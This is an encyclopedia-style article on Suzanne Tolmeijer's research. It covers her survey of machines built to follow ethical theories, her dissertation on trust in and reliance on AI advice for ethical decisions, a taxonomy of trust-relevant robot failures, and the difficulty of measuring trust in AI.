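# Suzanne Tolmeijer: research on machine ethics and trust in AI

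## Education, doctorate in Zurich and later positions

Suzanne Tolmeijer is a computer scientist who studies machines that take part in ethical decisions and the people who must decide whether to follow the machines' advice. She received her doctorate from the University of Zurich in 2022 under Abraham Bernstein, who leads a research group in its Department of Informatics. She is best known for a 2020 survey of software and robots built to follow ethical theories, and for experiments on how much people trust AI systems and follow their recommendations.

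The survey belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways, while the experiments belong to human-computer interaction, where researchers watch people use a system (or something that looks like one) and ask them about it. Both relate to the same practical worry. Because people disagree about ethics, any machine that makes an ethical decision will look wrong to somebody, and people may then stop using it. Nearly all of her papers present views she shares with her coauthors, and only the dissertation is hers alone.

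### Early work and the move to Zurich

Tolmeijer's first known publication is *Adaptive Training for Aggression De-escalation* (2015), a paper about teaching people to calm an aggressive person down. She wrote it with Tibor Bosse, Charlotte Gerritsen and Jeroen de Man for a 2014 symposium on artificial life and intelligent agents, and it is the earliest item in dblp's *Suzanne Tolmeijer*, her entry in a large computer science bibliography. Police officers, bus drivers and ambulance crews regularly face aggressive people, and most of them train through role play. *Simulation-based Training of Aggression De-escalation*, an outline of a research project called STRESS, argues for computer simulation instead, because role play is costly and hard to arrange, while trainees can repeat a simulated confrontation cheaply and often.

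It is less clear where she studied before Zurich. Her profile as a doctoral candidate, University of Zurich's *Suzanne Tolmeijer*, mentions a background in "socially-oriented artificial intelligence" but no earlier university. The aggression paper by Blankendaal, Bosse and colleagues suggests she may have studied in Amsterdam. *Are Aggressive Agents as Scary as Aggressive Humans?* lists Bosse and de Man at the Agent Systems Research Group at VU University Amsterdam, and Gerritsen at a Dutch institute for research on crime. However, writing a paper with people at a university does not show that she has a degree from it, and her earlier degrees remain undocumented.

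Tolmeijer was in Zurich by 9 October 2017, when she published two posts on the blog of Bernstein's Dynamic and Distributed Information Systems group, one about a colleague's thesis defence and one about a workshop on Wikidata (University of Zurich, *Einträge vom October 2017*, 2017). The posts do not show when she began her doctorate. She wrote for the blog until at least May 2020, covering conferences, colleagues' graduations and the group's year in 2018 (University of Zurich, *Einträge gespeichert als 'DDIS-People'*).

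### An ethics project in a data group

Ethics was an unusual subject for this group. Much of its work concerns the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data online in a form that programs can interpret and combine. Tolmeijer's thesis is the only one with a title that mentions ethics in the University of Zurich's *PhD Graduates*, a list of Bernstein's doctoral students since 2007. Other theses on the list cover topics such as processing continuous streams of data, organising crowds of online workers, and preventing epidemics by analysing networks of contacts. A few concern people and culture, including one on user interfaces that adapt to culture and one on cultural bias in personalised rankings.

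The group's interest in recommendation also explains an outlier among her publications. With 21 others, she co-wrote *Diversity in News Recommendations* (Bernstein, de Vreese et al., 2020), a manifesto that followed a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. Because it has so many authors, the manifesto is poor evidence of her own views on news.

The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) drew on philosophical knowledge from elsewhere in the university. Tolmeijer wrote it with Cristina Sarasua and Bernstein, who were also in informatics, and with Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, who held posts in ethics. Kneer, a philosopher, worked at the Centre for Ethics. Christen worked at the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine and at the Digital Society Initiative, the university's cross-faculty programme on digital technology and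 society. The initiative's ethics website carried Tolmeijer's profile.

Tolmeijer and colleagues write that they wanted both philosophers and computer scientists as authors because a philosopher working alone may produce a theory too abstract to program, while a computer scientist working alone may misunderstand a theory and still write a program that runs. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged which ethical theory each published system followed, and two computer scientists assessed the technical side. Kneer and Christen were co-authors again on the 2022 experiment about drones, joined by Serhiy Kandul, also of the University of Zurich.

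The science and technology arm of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, partly funded the survey through the Swiss Center for Drones and Robotics, which belongs to the Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport. A Swiss National Science Foundation grant for Kneer's project *Reading Guilty Minds* gave further support. The subject is clearly relevant to a defence office, since the survey lists soldiers, along with drivers and doctors, among those whose work machines are starting to do. The later experiment used scenarios from defence and from search and rescue. The researchers gave other reasons for that choice: research on AI and ethical decisions had concentrated on self-driving cars, and they expected autonomous AI in drones soon.

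### Machine ethics, trust and reliance

The survey uses an existing definition of machine ethics as the study of how machines' behavior affects their users and other machines. That definition alone would cover almost any study of technology and harm. Tolmeijer and colleagues narrow it by emphasizing design, specifically how to build a machine that could act ethically without a person directing it. Ethics guidelines, such as those of the European Commission or the OECD, differ from machine ethics because they address the people who make and use AI. In *Capable but Amoral?*, the report of the drone experiment, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) think such guidelines raise awareness but have little practical effect. Principles like fairness are hard to implement in software and conflict with one another, and whether a system satisfies a principle depends on how that principle is defined.

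In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues found two main kinds of reason for building ethics into machines. Some researchers want to prevent harm as machines gain more freedom to act. Others hope to learn about ethics itself, since programming a theory forces them to make it exact, and a few suggest that robots might one day behave better than people. One objection is that a machine should not act on its own where people cannot agree on the right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, as the distinction between active and passive euthanasia illustrates, and that keeping autonomous cars off the road means accepting accidents those cars could have avoided. This reply counters the assumption that inaction is neutral, but it doesn't help decide which ethical theory to program.

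By 2022 the emphasis had moved, and Tolmeijer and colleagues distinguished decisions that a machine must make alone because there is no time to ask anyone, as in a car crash, from decisions that people and machines can make together, as when doctors in an emergency choose whom to treat first. They judged shared decisions more promising for sensitive matters, where somebody has to justify the outcome. Trust and reliance become important when a person shares the decision, because it then matters a great deal whether that person takes the machine's advice.

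Trust is a person's belief that an agent will help them achieve their goal when the outcome is uncertain and harm is possible. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which means following or rejecting the agent's advice or decision. The drone paper illustrates the difference with a garden. Someone who goes on holiday can rely on a sprinkler to water the lawn. She can rely on a neighbour to water the hedge in the same way, if he will do it for his own sake because a dead hedge would spoil the view from his terrace. Trust involves more than this. On one philosophical account, when she trusts him and lets him know it, her expectation gives him a further reason to do the job, which it could not give a sprinkler.

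Tolmeijer and her co-authors distinguish trust from reliance, drawing on philosophers, who usually reserve trust for persons. On a strict reading, people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. The researchers still ask people about their trust in AI, as most others in their field do. They also have an empirical reason for the distinction. Earlier work had found that the trust people report may not match how they then behave, so a questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did.

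### The dissertation

Tolmeijer's 199-page dissertation is titled *The Right Thing To Do?: Artificial Intelligence for Ethical Decision Making* (2022). Bernstein's list of graduates dates her defence to 2022, and the university's repository received the text on 27 December of that year, according to her record. She asks whether and how AI for ethical decisions can be designed in a way that its users find acceptable, which is a narrower question than whether such a system would decide correctly. She notes that ethics lacks a "ground truth", an agreed set of right answers for judging a machine's decisions, and she studies users instead.

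She arranges the research as a design cycle, the sequence of steps that developers repeat when they build a new technology. The initial planning step is the literature review in the 2020 survey, which showed little agreement on which ethical theory or type of AI to use. Most existing systems were prototypes, so researchers had no mature system for testing how people react to an ethical AI. She therefore used a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants interact with what they believe is a working AI while researchers secretly control its answers.

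The next phase, planning and requirements, is an experiment on how a system's mistakes affect its users. Mistakes lowered both trust and reliance, especially when they occurred during the first interaction. Tolmeijer explains that mistakes belong in a thesis on ethics because people can easily judge an AI's decision to be wrong where opinions differ about what is right. The reasoning is plausible but assumes a lot, since people could well react differently to a system that gets a fact wrong and one that ranks two values in an order they reject. An inaccurate answer is wrong by a standard that both sides can check, but a moral decision that a user dislikes may not be.

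For the analysis and implementation phase, she classifies AI mistakes and offers ways to repair the harm each does to trust. The cycle reflects the order of presentation more than the order in which she did the work. The paper on trust-relevant failures and their remedies appeared in 2020 at a conference on human-robot interaction, and the paper on first impressions followed in 2021.

In the drone experiment, which makes up the testing part, participants placed more moral trust in a human expert, meaning trust that the expert is sincere and ethical, and held humans more responsible. They had more capacity trust in the AI, meaning trust that it is able and dependable, and more trust in it overall. The paper won an honorable mention in 2022 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, as Bernstein announced on the University of Zurich group's blog that May.

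In the evaluation phase, Tolmeijer builds on this result to propose that if people see different strengths in humans and in AI, and both matter for ethical decisions, the two should work as a team. She calls this human-autonomy teaming. AI would need further development in five areas before it could be a proper team member: agency, communication, shared mental models (a common understanding of the task and of each other), intent and interdependence. Her profile as a doctoral candidate already lists human-autonomy teaming among her current topics, so she was working on the idea before she finished the thesis.

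The proposal relies heavily on participants' perceptions. They thought the AI was more capable, but it was simulated, so their opinion does not show that any real system has those strengths. The conclusion follows fairly well as advice on what users will accept. Justifying giving AI a share in ethical decisions would also require evidence that the resulting decisions are good, and it is hard to say what that evidence would look like without a ground truth.

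### Hamburg and after

After Zurich she went to the University of Hamburg as a postdoctoral researcher in socio-technical systems design, a field that treats a technology and the people and organisations around it as one system. The university's page *Dr. Suzanne Tolmeijer* lists her as a former member who was there "until 2023", but gives no starting date. Her address on the drone paper in the spring of 2022 was still Zurich, so the post was probably short.

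No university page or publication record documents a position after 2023. The last item in *Suzanne Tolmeijer*, a page in an index of computer-science authors, is a May 2024 paper on the debate about the ethics of autonomous vehicles. The index lists ten papers over ten years, or nine if the news manifesto, which appears twice, is counted once. Bernstein co-authored five of the seven published between 2020 and 2022.

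## The survey of machines built to follow ethical theories

Tolmeijer and colleagues thought that some earlier overviews of machine ethics confused the ethical theory in a machine with the technique used to program it, and that none had tested its categories on a large set of papers. The classification in their 2020 survey has three dimensions: the ethical theory, the non-technical choices made in implementing it, and the technology.

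The researchers call a machine with some ethical theory built into it an "ethical machine" rather than the more common "artificial moral agent". Some philosophers think a moral agent needs consciousness and intentions, and the researchers did not want to take a side on that through their choice of term.

### How they selected and classified the papers

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "roboethics" and "artificial morality". The search returned 706 results, of which 37 met the criteria. They then searched by hand through related work and other papers by the same first authors, and repeated this until they found nothing new. They ended up with 49 papers describing 48 machines.

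To qualify for the survey, a paper had to present a working system, a description detailed enough to build one from, or a programming language for ethical cases. The system had to be explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, and ethical behaviour had to be the paper's main focus. The researchers left out purely theoretical work, studies of human moral judgment that nobody had turned into a program, and simulations in which artificial agents develop their own ethics.

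The three assessors of the ethical theories discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus on all but four papers, which they labelled "ambiguous". The team also sent a draft to 45 authors whose systems it had classified. Eighteen replied. Six agreed with the classification, and twelve proposed changes (mostly minor) or extra citations. The team then changed six features in its classification of four papers. This is a useful check, but the other 27 authors did not reply, so it is unclear whether they accept their labels.

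### The types of ethical theory

Tolmeijer and colleagues explain the main theories with an example in which teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway until a woman helps him. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and they approve of hers because the pain and humiliation she spares the man outweigh the teenagers' amusement. Deontologists judge an action by rules or duties, and she followed the duty to help people in distress. Virtue ethicists look at the character an action shows, which here is benevolent and brave. Particularists doubt that any general principle fits every situation. They treat rules as rough guides and hold that a feature that matters morally in one case may not matter in another.

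Each theory creates its own difficulties for a programmer. The last column below counts the systems in the survey's classification. The total is 50 because one paper describes two systems.

| Type | What makes an action right | Difficulty in a machine | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | It follows moral rules or duties | Rules conflict, and every exception makes them longer | 15 |
| Consequentialism | It produces the most well-being | Results are hard to foresee, measure and add up | 9 |
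| Virtue ethics | It shows good character | A machine may have no character, and actions alone do not reveal one | 0 |
| Particularism | It suits the particular situation | The machine must handle new cases without general rules | 2 |
| Hybrid | Depends on two or more theories | The theories may disagree | 12 |
| Configurable | Depends on the theory the user picks | The user has to choose well | 4 |
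| Ambiguous | No clear ethical theory | Varies | 8 |

People can easily underestimate how hard it is to measure results. In thought experiments about runaway trolleys, the best outcome is usually the one with the most survivors. In real life people also care about happiness and health, and two reasonable ways of measuring these can lead to different actions.

Some hybrid systems rank their theories. A program by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues first checks whether a case involves a "sacred value", which it treats as a matter of duty, and compares the benefits of each option only if it finds none. A configurable framework for self-driving cars, by Thornton and colleagues, combines several theories. Rules and outcomes determine the penalties and constraints on driving, while virtue ethics gives each type of vehicle its own goals, so an ambulance is penalized less than a taxi for breaking a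 traffic rule.

The paper with two systems illustrates why it helps to separate theory from technology. One program, Jeremy, is named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and the other, W.D., after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote about duties. Jeremy calculates the utility of each option and picks the highest. W.D. asks the user how far each option satisfies or violates a list of duties, and picks the option with the highest weighted sum. The two use the same technique, optimization, to follow rival theories, so which theory a program is labelled with depends heavily on what the authors take its numbers to stand for.

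### A medical adviser as a worked example

The second dimension starts with how ethics is built into the machine. In a top-down approach, people program principles they already hold. This makes the machine predictable, but its makers first have to interpret vague principles and may distort them. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, and it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. A hybrid approach combines the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues took this distinction from a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach. They added the type of output, the method of evaluation, whether the system serves one domain, and whether it allows for people with different ethical views.

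MedEthEx, a 2006 system by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, advises health care workers who face an ethical dilemma. It uses duties drawn from a well-known set of principles of biomedical ethics, and these duties can conflict. Respecting a patient's refusal of treatment, for instance, may mean failing to protect her from harm. Experts trained the system on cases of a particular type of dilemma, and it derived a principle for deciding between the duties. When a health care worker enters a new case, the system applies this principle and recommends an action.

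In the first dimension, MedEthEx is deontological because it works with duties. In the second, it is a hybrid because people supplied the duties and the system learned from cases how to decide between them. The survey also uses "hybrid" for systems that mix ethical theories, which MedEthEx does not do. It chooses actions in medicine and makes no allowance for differing ethical views. Its makers tested it against expert opinion. In the third dimension, it combines a structured store of knowledge with inductive logic, which derives general rules from examples. It takes cases described in structured language and explains its advice, but the MedEthEx paper gives only some of the details needed to rebuild it.

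This is a compact way to compare MedEthEx with 47 other machines. It omits how often the experts agreed with the advice and how hard the cases were, which are the things a hospital would most want to know. A system that passed a test of five easy cases would get the same label as one that passed a test of five hundred hard ones.

### The field in 2020

About half of the systems rely on a single type of theory and about a quarter are hybrids. This surprised Tolmeijer and colleagues, because researchers had been calling for hybrids for years. No system uses virtue ethics alone, probably because rules and outcomes are easier to program than character. However, this finding depends on the team's debatable decision to class a 2008 system by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon as consequentialist. The team noted that others, including Bench-Capon, see virtue ethics in the approach.

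Most authors worked top-down, and logical reasoning was the most common technology. Only about 10% relied purely on learning. Nearly three quarters proposed a general method without a specific domain in mind, and about half allowed for machines with different ethics.

The systems were also hard to use and check. About 35% explained their output, 27% could process a case without manual preparation, about 20% had a user interface, and under 17% accepted user feedback. Few papers included source code. Over half of the authors either did not evaluate their system or did so informally, for example by walking through a scenario or remarking that the results looked reasonable. The rest used tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers.

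Tolmeijer and colleagues blame some of this on how the field is organized. They call it a "polycentric oligarchy", in which scholars confirm the assumptions of others in their own cluster and rarely talk to other clusters. For instance, one cluster translates ethical theories into logic, and another applies modern machine learning.

### Why ethical machines are hard to evaluate

A program that labels a photograph "giraffe" is either right or wrong, but philosophers dispute whether objective moral facts exist. Even those who believe in them admit that they are harder to establish than the contents of a photograph. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three substitutes for a ground truth and find problems with each. Ordinary people disagree across cultures and within countries, and a large majority can be wrong, as when much of the world accepted slavery. Experts in ethics also disagree, and some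 research casts doubt on whether their expertise improves their judgment. Much of everyday morality is outside the law's scope. Lying, for example, is usually legal, but people would be outraged by a machine that constantly deceived them.

A program can formally prove that a machine obeys its specification in every possible state, but somebody still has to write a specification that people accept.

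The researchers then counter their own argument by noting that extreme dilemmas are rare and that, in many domains, laypeople and experts largely agree on how to behave. The lack of a ground truth may therefore matter little in practice, as long as ethical machines make only mundane decisions.

That condition excludes a lot. A system that reminds patients to take their medicine might meet it, but the survey also includes designs for self-driving cars and lethal military robots. Scale adds to the problem, because a million cars running the same software would probably face real dilemmas regularly, even if a single driver may never face one. The reply is convincing as advice about where to start, but much less convincing as a reason to stop worrying about evaluation.

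### The recommendations and the survey's limits

Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend creating benchmarks for specific domains, which they consider as important as building the machines. Experts in a domain would collect typical cases and the answers they agree on, so that researchers could compare machines on the same cases. Such a benchmark could expose a system that fails easy cases, but it could not show which system handles disputed cases well, because experts would have left those out.

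They also want authors to publish their code and to give their systems explanations, user interfaces and ways to accept feedback. The case for publishing code is probably the strongest in the survey, because it is based on a simple count and doesn't depend on agreement about ethics. If anything, the count makes the field look better than it is, because the selection criteria had already excluded proposals without any implementation details.

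As an alternative to autonomous decisions, Tolmeijer and her co-authors suggest decision support, which can range from summarizing data to recommending an action. They expected people to accept this more easily and thought general-purpose AI was still out of reach. In a later experiment, Tolmeijer found that people do follow an AI's advice in moral dilemmas, so the quality of that advice needs evaluating even when a person is in charge.

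The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed papers, that few people did the classifying, and that they kept only one paper when an author had several on similar systems. Each of the 49 papers accounts for about two percentage points, so large differences in the results are more meaningful than small ones.

A more serious limit is that the survey covers only explicit ethical theories, meaning those programmed directly into the machine. The researchers apply this restriction unevenly. They cite a paper by Wu and Lin, whose system learns from human data, as an example of work they excluded, but they also include it in their classification as "ambiguous". Their search terms also left out "value alignment", which many machine learning researchers use for the problem of making AI act in accordance with human values. The low share of learning systems in the survey is therefore partly a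 result of its selection criteria and search terms.

### How later researchers use the survey

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. It largely follows the survey's search method, but adds "value alignment" to the search terms. It reports steady growth since 2020 and a peak in 2023, which suggests that the survey covered the field just before this kind of work became more common.

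Most of the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed did not state an ethical theory, so they had to infer one. They generally counted a system as consequentialist unless its authors mentioned rules or norms. Four papers used virtue ethics. There were still no shared benchmarks, and most teams invented their own test settings, including a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which it is wrong to eat the ghosts. The teams usually compared an ethical system with one that had no ethics, so their results do not show which approach to ethics works better.

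Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, has responded most directly to the virtue ethics gap. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) uses the three dimensions to describe the field and cites the survey for the near absence of virtue ethics. Stenseke then designs artificial agents that acquire virtues through machine learning and tests them in a simulated tragedy of the commons, where individuals can ruin a shared resource by each taking too much.

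Stenseke also doubts that ethical theory is a good basis for building machines. People need judgment to apply a theory well, including a sense of when it does not fit, and he argues that machines lack the necessary capacities. Programmers can also turn one theory into many algorithms that need very different amounts of time, memory and knowledge. This weakens the first dimension of the survey, since two "consequentialist" machines may have little in common. He gives more weight to work based on the science of human moral decisions, such as a 2016 model by José-Antonio Cervantes and colleagues that imitates processes in the brain and is one of the survey's "ambiguous" cases.

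Other researchers set ethical theories aside. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 articles and credited the survey with a way to categorize the literature. They wanted to describe alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, so they grouped the articles by themes such as teamwork and conflicting values. A developer choosing between known techniques would still get more from the survey.

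Researchers also still build the kind of machine the survey describes. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) covers ethical machines whose makers evaluate them formally. One method is the Andersons' "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. The test still relies on expert opinion as the ground truth.

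### Language models and the taxonomy

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, would probably not have qualified for the survey, because ethical behaviour is not their main focus. Their developers typically train them on huge amounts of text, then on selected examples, and then on people's ratings of their answers, as *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes. The ratings reflect the values of the raters and of the company that employs them.

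If one classified such a model anyway, as with MedEthEx, its technology would be neural networks and reinforcement learning. It would accept ordinary language, process it automatically, produce explanations on request and have a user interface. These features separated good systems from poor ones in 2020, but would no longer distinguish between systems.

The second dimension has lasted better, and researchers still classify work on language models as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives Delphi, a model that learned to predict moral judgments from 1.7 million human annotations, as an example of the bottom-up approach. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) favors starting top-down from stated principles, for transparency. According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), top-down methods are still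 rigid when applied to language models, and bottom-up methods still cannot justify their answers. The distinction is fifteen years older than the survey, so its popularity is weak evidence of the survey's influence.

The ethical theory is the hardest of the survey's dimensions to fill in. MedEthEx's makers chose its theory, whereas researchers now examine a finished model to find out which theory it resembles, as the title *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) indicates. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that rewarding a machine for the outcomes of its actions leads naturally to consequentialism. If so, the training method can favour one theory, and the survey's dimensions are less independent than its layout implies.

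Some researchers use moral psychology instead. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models a questionnaire about the concerns underlying people's moral judgments. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as models became more capable. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman (2025) found that the models made broadly similar ethical judgments, emphasizing fairness and minimizing harm. The two findings are compatible, since models can reach similar verdicts while weighing the underlying concerns differently.

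Benchmarks now exist, including *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) for moral reasoning and *MoralityGym* (2026) for agents that make a series of decisions. The lack of ground truth remains a problem. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) trains a model to judge whether its own actions are ethical, and notes that developers need principles to implement but there are no agreed ones. Because the model judges its actions with the same reasoning that produced them, it is unclear who would check its judgments.

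Explanations have become harder to interpret as well. A rule-based system like MedEthEx can cite the principle it applied. A language model can always produce a fluent justification, but Neuman points out that researchers have no settled method for telling whether that justification describes the model's actual computation or was made up afterwards. A survey of today's systems could therefore record almost all of them as giving explanations, and readers would learn very little from that result.

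## Papers on how AI systems fail and what trust in them means

Three of Tolmeijer's other papers deal with what people expect of machines and what happens when machines don't meet those expectations. One classifies the ways a robot can fail, and another examines whether measuring trust helps people design AI systems. Neither reports an experiment on users. The third, on self-driving cars, draws on an online experiment with 406 people, though it reads partly like a commentary on a public debate.

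### Four types of robot failure

*Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) classifies the failures that can make users lose trust in a robot and matches each type with possible repairs. Its seven authors, whose fields range from philosophy to logic, began the work at a Dagstuhl seminar. The paper won an honorable mention at the 2020 Human-Robot Interaction conference, Tolmeijer reported in *Human Robot Interaction 2020* (2020), a post on her group's blog. It defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on a robot to carry out its duties. This is closer to reliance than the definition in her later drone paper.

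The classification depends on who acted, whether the robot's makers intended the behavior, and whether the robot should still behave that way in hindsight. In a design failure, the robot acts as its makers intended, but they made a poor choice, such as a command that users find unintuitive. In a system failure, the robot does not act as intended, for example when it stops in the middle of a room for no reason.

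In an expectation failure, the robot behaves correctly and as intended, but the user expected something else. The robot may do something unexpected (commission) or fail to do something expected (omission). In a user failure, the person does something wrong, deliberately, like sabotaging the robot, or by accident, like standing in its way. A user failure matters for trust only if it leads to one of the other types of failure.

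Tolmeijer and colleagues then treat lost trust as a risk. They score each failure from 1 to 4 on how often it happens and how badly it affects trust, and multiply the two scores. The scores below are for a robot that spent a total of just over a year in a care home, where it gave information and joined therapy sessions.

| Failure | Likelihood | Impact on trust | Risk | Proposed repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
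| Design | 3 | 2 | 6 | Redesign, explanation, apology |
| System: hardware | 1 | 3 | 3 | Fix, explanation, apology, workaround |
| System: software | 3 | 3 | 9 | Fix, explanation, apology, workaround |
| Expectation: commission | 2 | 4 | 8 | Explanation, apology, redesign, training |
| Expectation: omission | 3 | 2 | 6 | Explanation, apology, redesign, training |
| User: intentional | 2 | 1 | 2 | Ask for a justification, show emotion, call an authority figure, redesign |
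| User: unintentional | 2 | 3 | 6 | Training, redesign |

The scores in the table are rough. The robot had to ask for help with navigation 1,605 times, about once every two hours of operation. People used it about 3.5 times an hour, so it got stuck about once in seven interactions, and the researchers gave this a likelihood score of 3, which stands for one in ten. Only three of the seven likelihood scores are based on logs. The impact scores are based on the researchers' reading of interviews and other qualitative material, so the table is not evidence that one type of failure harms trust more than another.

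The repairs for user failures are the most speculative, because the researchers found almost no work on what a robot should do when people misbehave. One of the few relevant findings was that children who bullied robots in shopping malls typically stopped only when they got bored or their parents stepped in.

### Taking a mishap through the scheme

A user might send a robot somewhere and see it start turning on the spot because it is using its laser scanner to work out exactly where it is. Its makers intended this behavior and the robot should keep doing it, so this is an expectation failure of commission, and the first repair to try is an explanation.

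Tolmeijer and colleagues show how software could use the robot's plan to generate an explanation of why it turns. The plan has two actions, turning and driving, each defined by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. Turning deletes "position poorly known" and adds "position well known". Driving requires "position well known" and adds "at the destination". The software looks for the smallest set of facts that turning adds and the plan needs. Here that set contains only "position well known", so the robot can say that it turns to determine its position, which it needs to do to reach the destination.

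They add that a design failure probably caused the surprise, since the robot should have explained itself better, and that designers should deal with that failure first.

A real mishap from the care home is harder to classify. One participant called the robot "stupid" because it would start talking to a wall. The researchers count this as a commission failure and cite it as an example of how badly such failures damage trust. But they also say the robot had misclassified something, so it was not doing what its makers intended, and their own definitions make that a software failure. The classification affects the remedy, because an explanation may satisfy someone puzzled by a turning robot, while a robot that talks to walls has to be fixed.

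A taxonomy like this can show that failures differ in ways a designer should notice and reveal repairs that nobody has studied. Experiments are needed to test whether the types of failure affect trust differently and whether the repairs work.

### Later experiments on failure and repair

Several recent experiments are relevant to the scheme, although they were not designed to test it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 participants in a simulated military mission followed a human or robotic partner that led them into an explosive. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the danger. After the first explanation, participants' ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered at least partly. After the second, the ability rating recovered and the integrity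 rating barely changed, but the benevolence rating fell further.

The weak sensor is a system failure in the 2020 scheme. The risky route looks like an expectation failure. The scheme recommends explanation for those, but here the explanation made one part of trust worse. Whether the route is an expectation failure depends on whether the robot should choose it again, and a commander in a hurry could easily disagree about that with the soldier who met the explosive. The scheme relies on somebody being able to settle that question, but people often disagree about the answer when the decision is a moral one.

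In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), Violette, Wu and colleagues showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −5 to 5. The average score fell by 3.4 points after the arm pushed the bottle without gripping it, and by 2.5 after it froze. When the arm skillfully moved the wrong object, the change ranged from a fall of 1.7 to a slight rise.

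All of these are system failures in the 2020 scheme, so that category may be too broad to predict how people react. But the evidence is weak, because the differences between failures missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence (q = 0.068, above the 0.05 cutoff). Seeing the robot succeed afterwards restored its score without an apology.

In the experiment reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), the most effective repair was compensating the user, which is not among the repairs proposed in 2020. Tolmeijer and her co-authors had also called for research on repeated failures. According to the literature reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate, and a broken promise can leave users with less trust than a simpler repair would have.

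A deeper problem is that repairing trust is not always desirable. In the dissertation *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) argues that trust should match how trustworthy the system is. Tolmeijer and her co-authors know that too much trust is dangerous, and cite an experiment in which people overtrusted an emergency robot even though half of them had just watched it navigate badly. But their risk score counts only lost trust as damage. If a robot gets stuck once in seven interactions, trusting it less is sensible, and a very persuasive apology could do harm.

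### Whether a trust score can guide design

To match trust to trustworthiness, somebody has to measure both. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, doubt that researchers can yet do this in a way that helps designers. Michaela Benk and Andrea Ferrario of ETH Zurich drafted the workshop paper with Tolmeijer's support, so it says less about her own views than the taxonomy does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

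1. Researchers disagree about what trust in AI is. They study "calibrated trust", "appropriate trust", "reliance" and more, so their results are hard to compare.
2. Their experiments leave out much of real life. Often a crowd worker checks a series of AI outputs in a single session, with nothing much at stake and no time for trust to develop.
3. The resulting score has no clear meaning. Nobody can say what a 5 on a seven-point scale amounts to, or whether the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 5 to 6. That would take a model that relates trust to things like risk, and the authors knew of no study of people using AI that had applied one.
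4. Comparing trust with trustworthiness could give the score a meaning, but researchers would first have to specify what users should trust the system to do and measure how well it does it. They have a clear method only for simple cases, such as a model's stated accuracy.
5. Even a clear difference between two designs does not tell a designer which to build, because usability, performance and company requirements matter too.

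At best, they conclude, a trust score is one of many inputs.

The best objection is that experiments compare groups. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a system and one group reports more trust, the version probably made the difference, regardless of what a score of 5 means. Benk and colleagues anticipate the point about comparison and reply that researchers cannot even make sense of the variation within each group unless they understand the values and measure them consistently. They ask how anyone could compare the same trust score for a self-driving car when the worst outcome is a delay in one scenario and a passenger's death in the other.

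The same trust score can come from situations with very different stakes, which is a good argument against comparing scores across studies. The argument is less convincing within one experiment, where everyone faces the same scenario and random assignment balances out the uncontrolled variation on average. The fifth premise still holds, however. A version that raises trust in an unreliable system is a worse design, and comparing trust scores alone cannot show that.

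### Trust in the whole system

Benk and colleagues also object that most experiments involve one person supervising one AI. They prefer to study the whole socio-technical system, including its people and rules. Their example is an AI that detects small fractures in X-rays at an orthopaedic clinic. If a patient discusses its finding with a doctor, a questionnaire about "the AI" cannot separate the patient's trust in the AI from their trust in the doctor and in the doctor's use of the AI.

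They propose two approaches. The first is to list everyone involved, measure trust in each interaction at several times, and combine the results, for example in a weighted average. This could show a designer where trust is low. But it requires many more of the scores they have just called uninterpretable, and an average could look acceptable in a clinic where doctors trust the AI too much and patients trust it too little.

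The second proposal is to stop measuring trust and instead measure things that help people use AI well. One of these is critiquing, where a user challenges the system's answer. A patient might point out that his hand is neither painful nor swollen, and the doctor and AI might answer that the fracture is small enough to explain this. Researchers could count the exchanges, time how long agreement takes, and record how the patient's confidence in the doctor and AI changes. The last measure closely resembles a trust score, but this proposal is still the more useful of the two because a designer can act on a finding that patients have no way to challenge a diagnosis. The paper reports no experiments on whether critiquing leads to better decisions.

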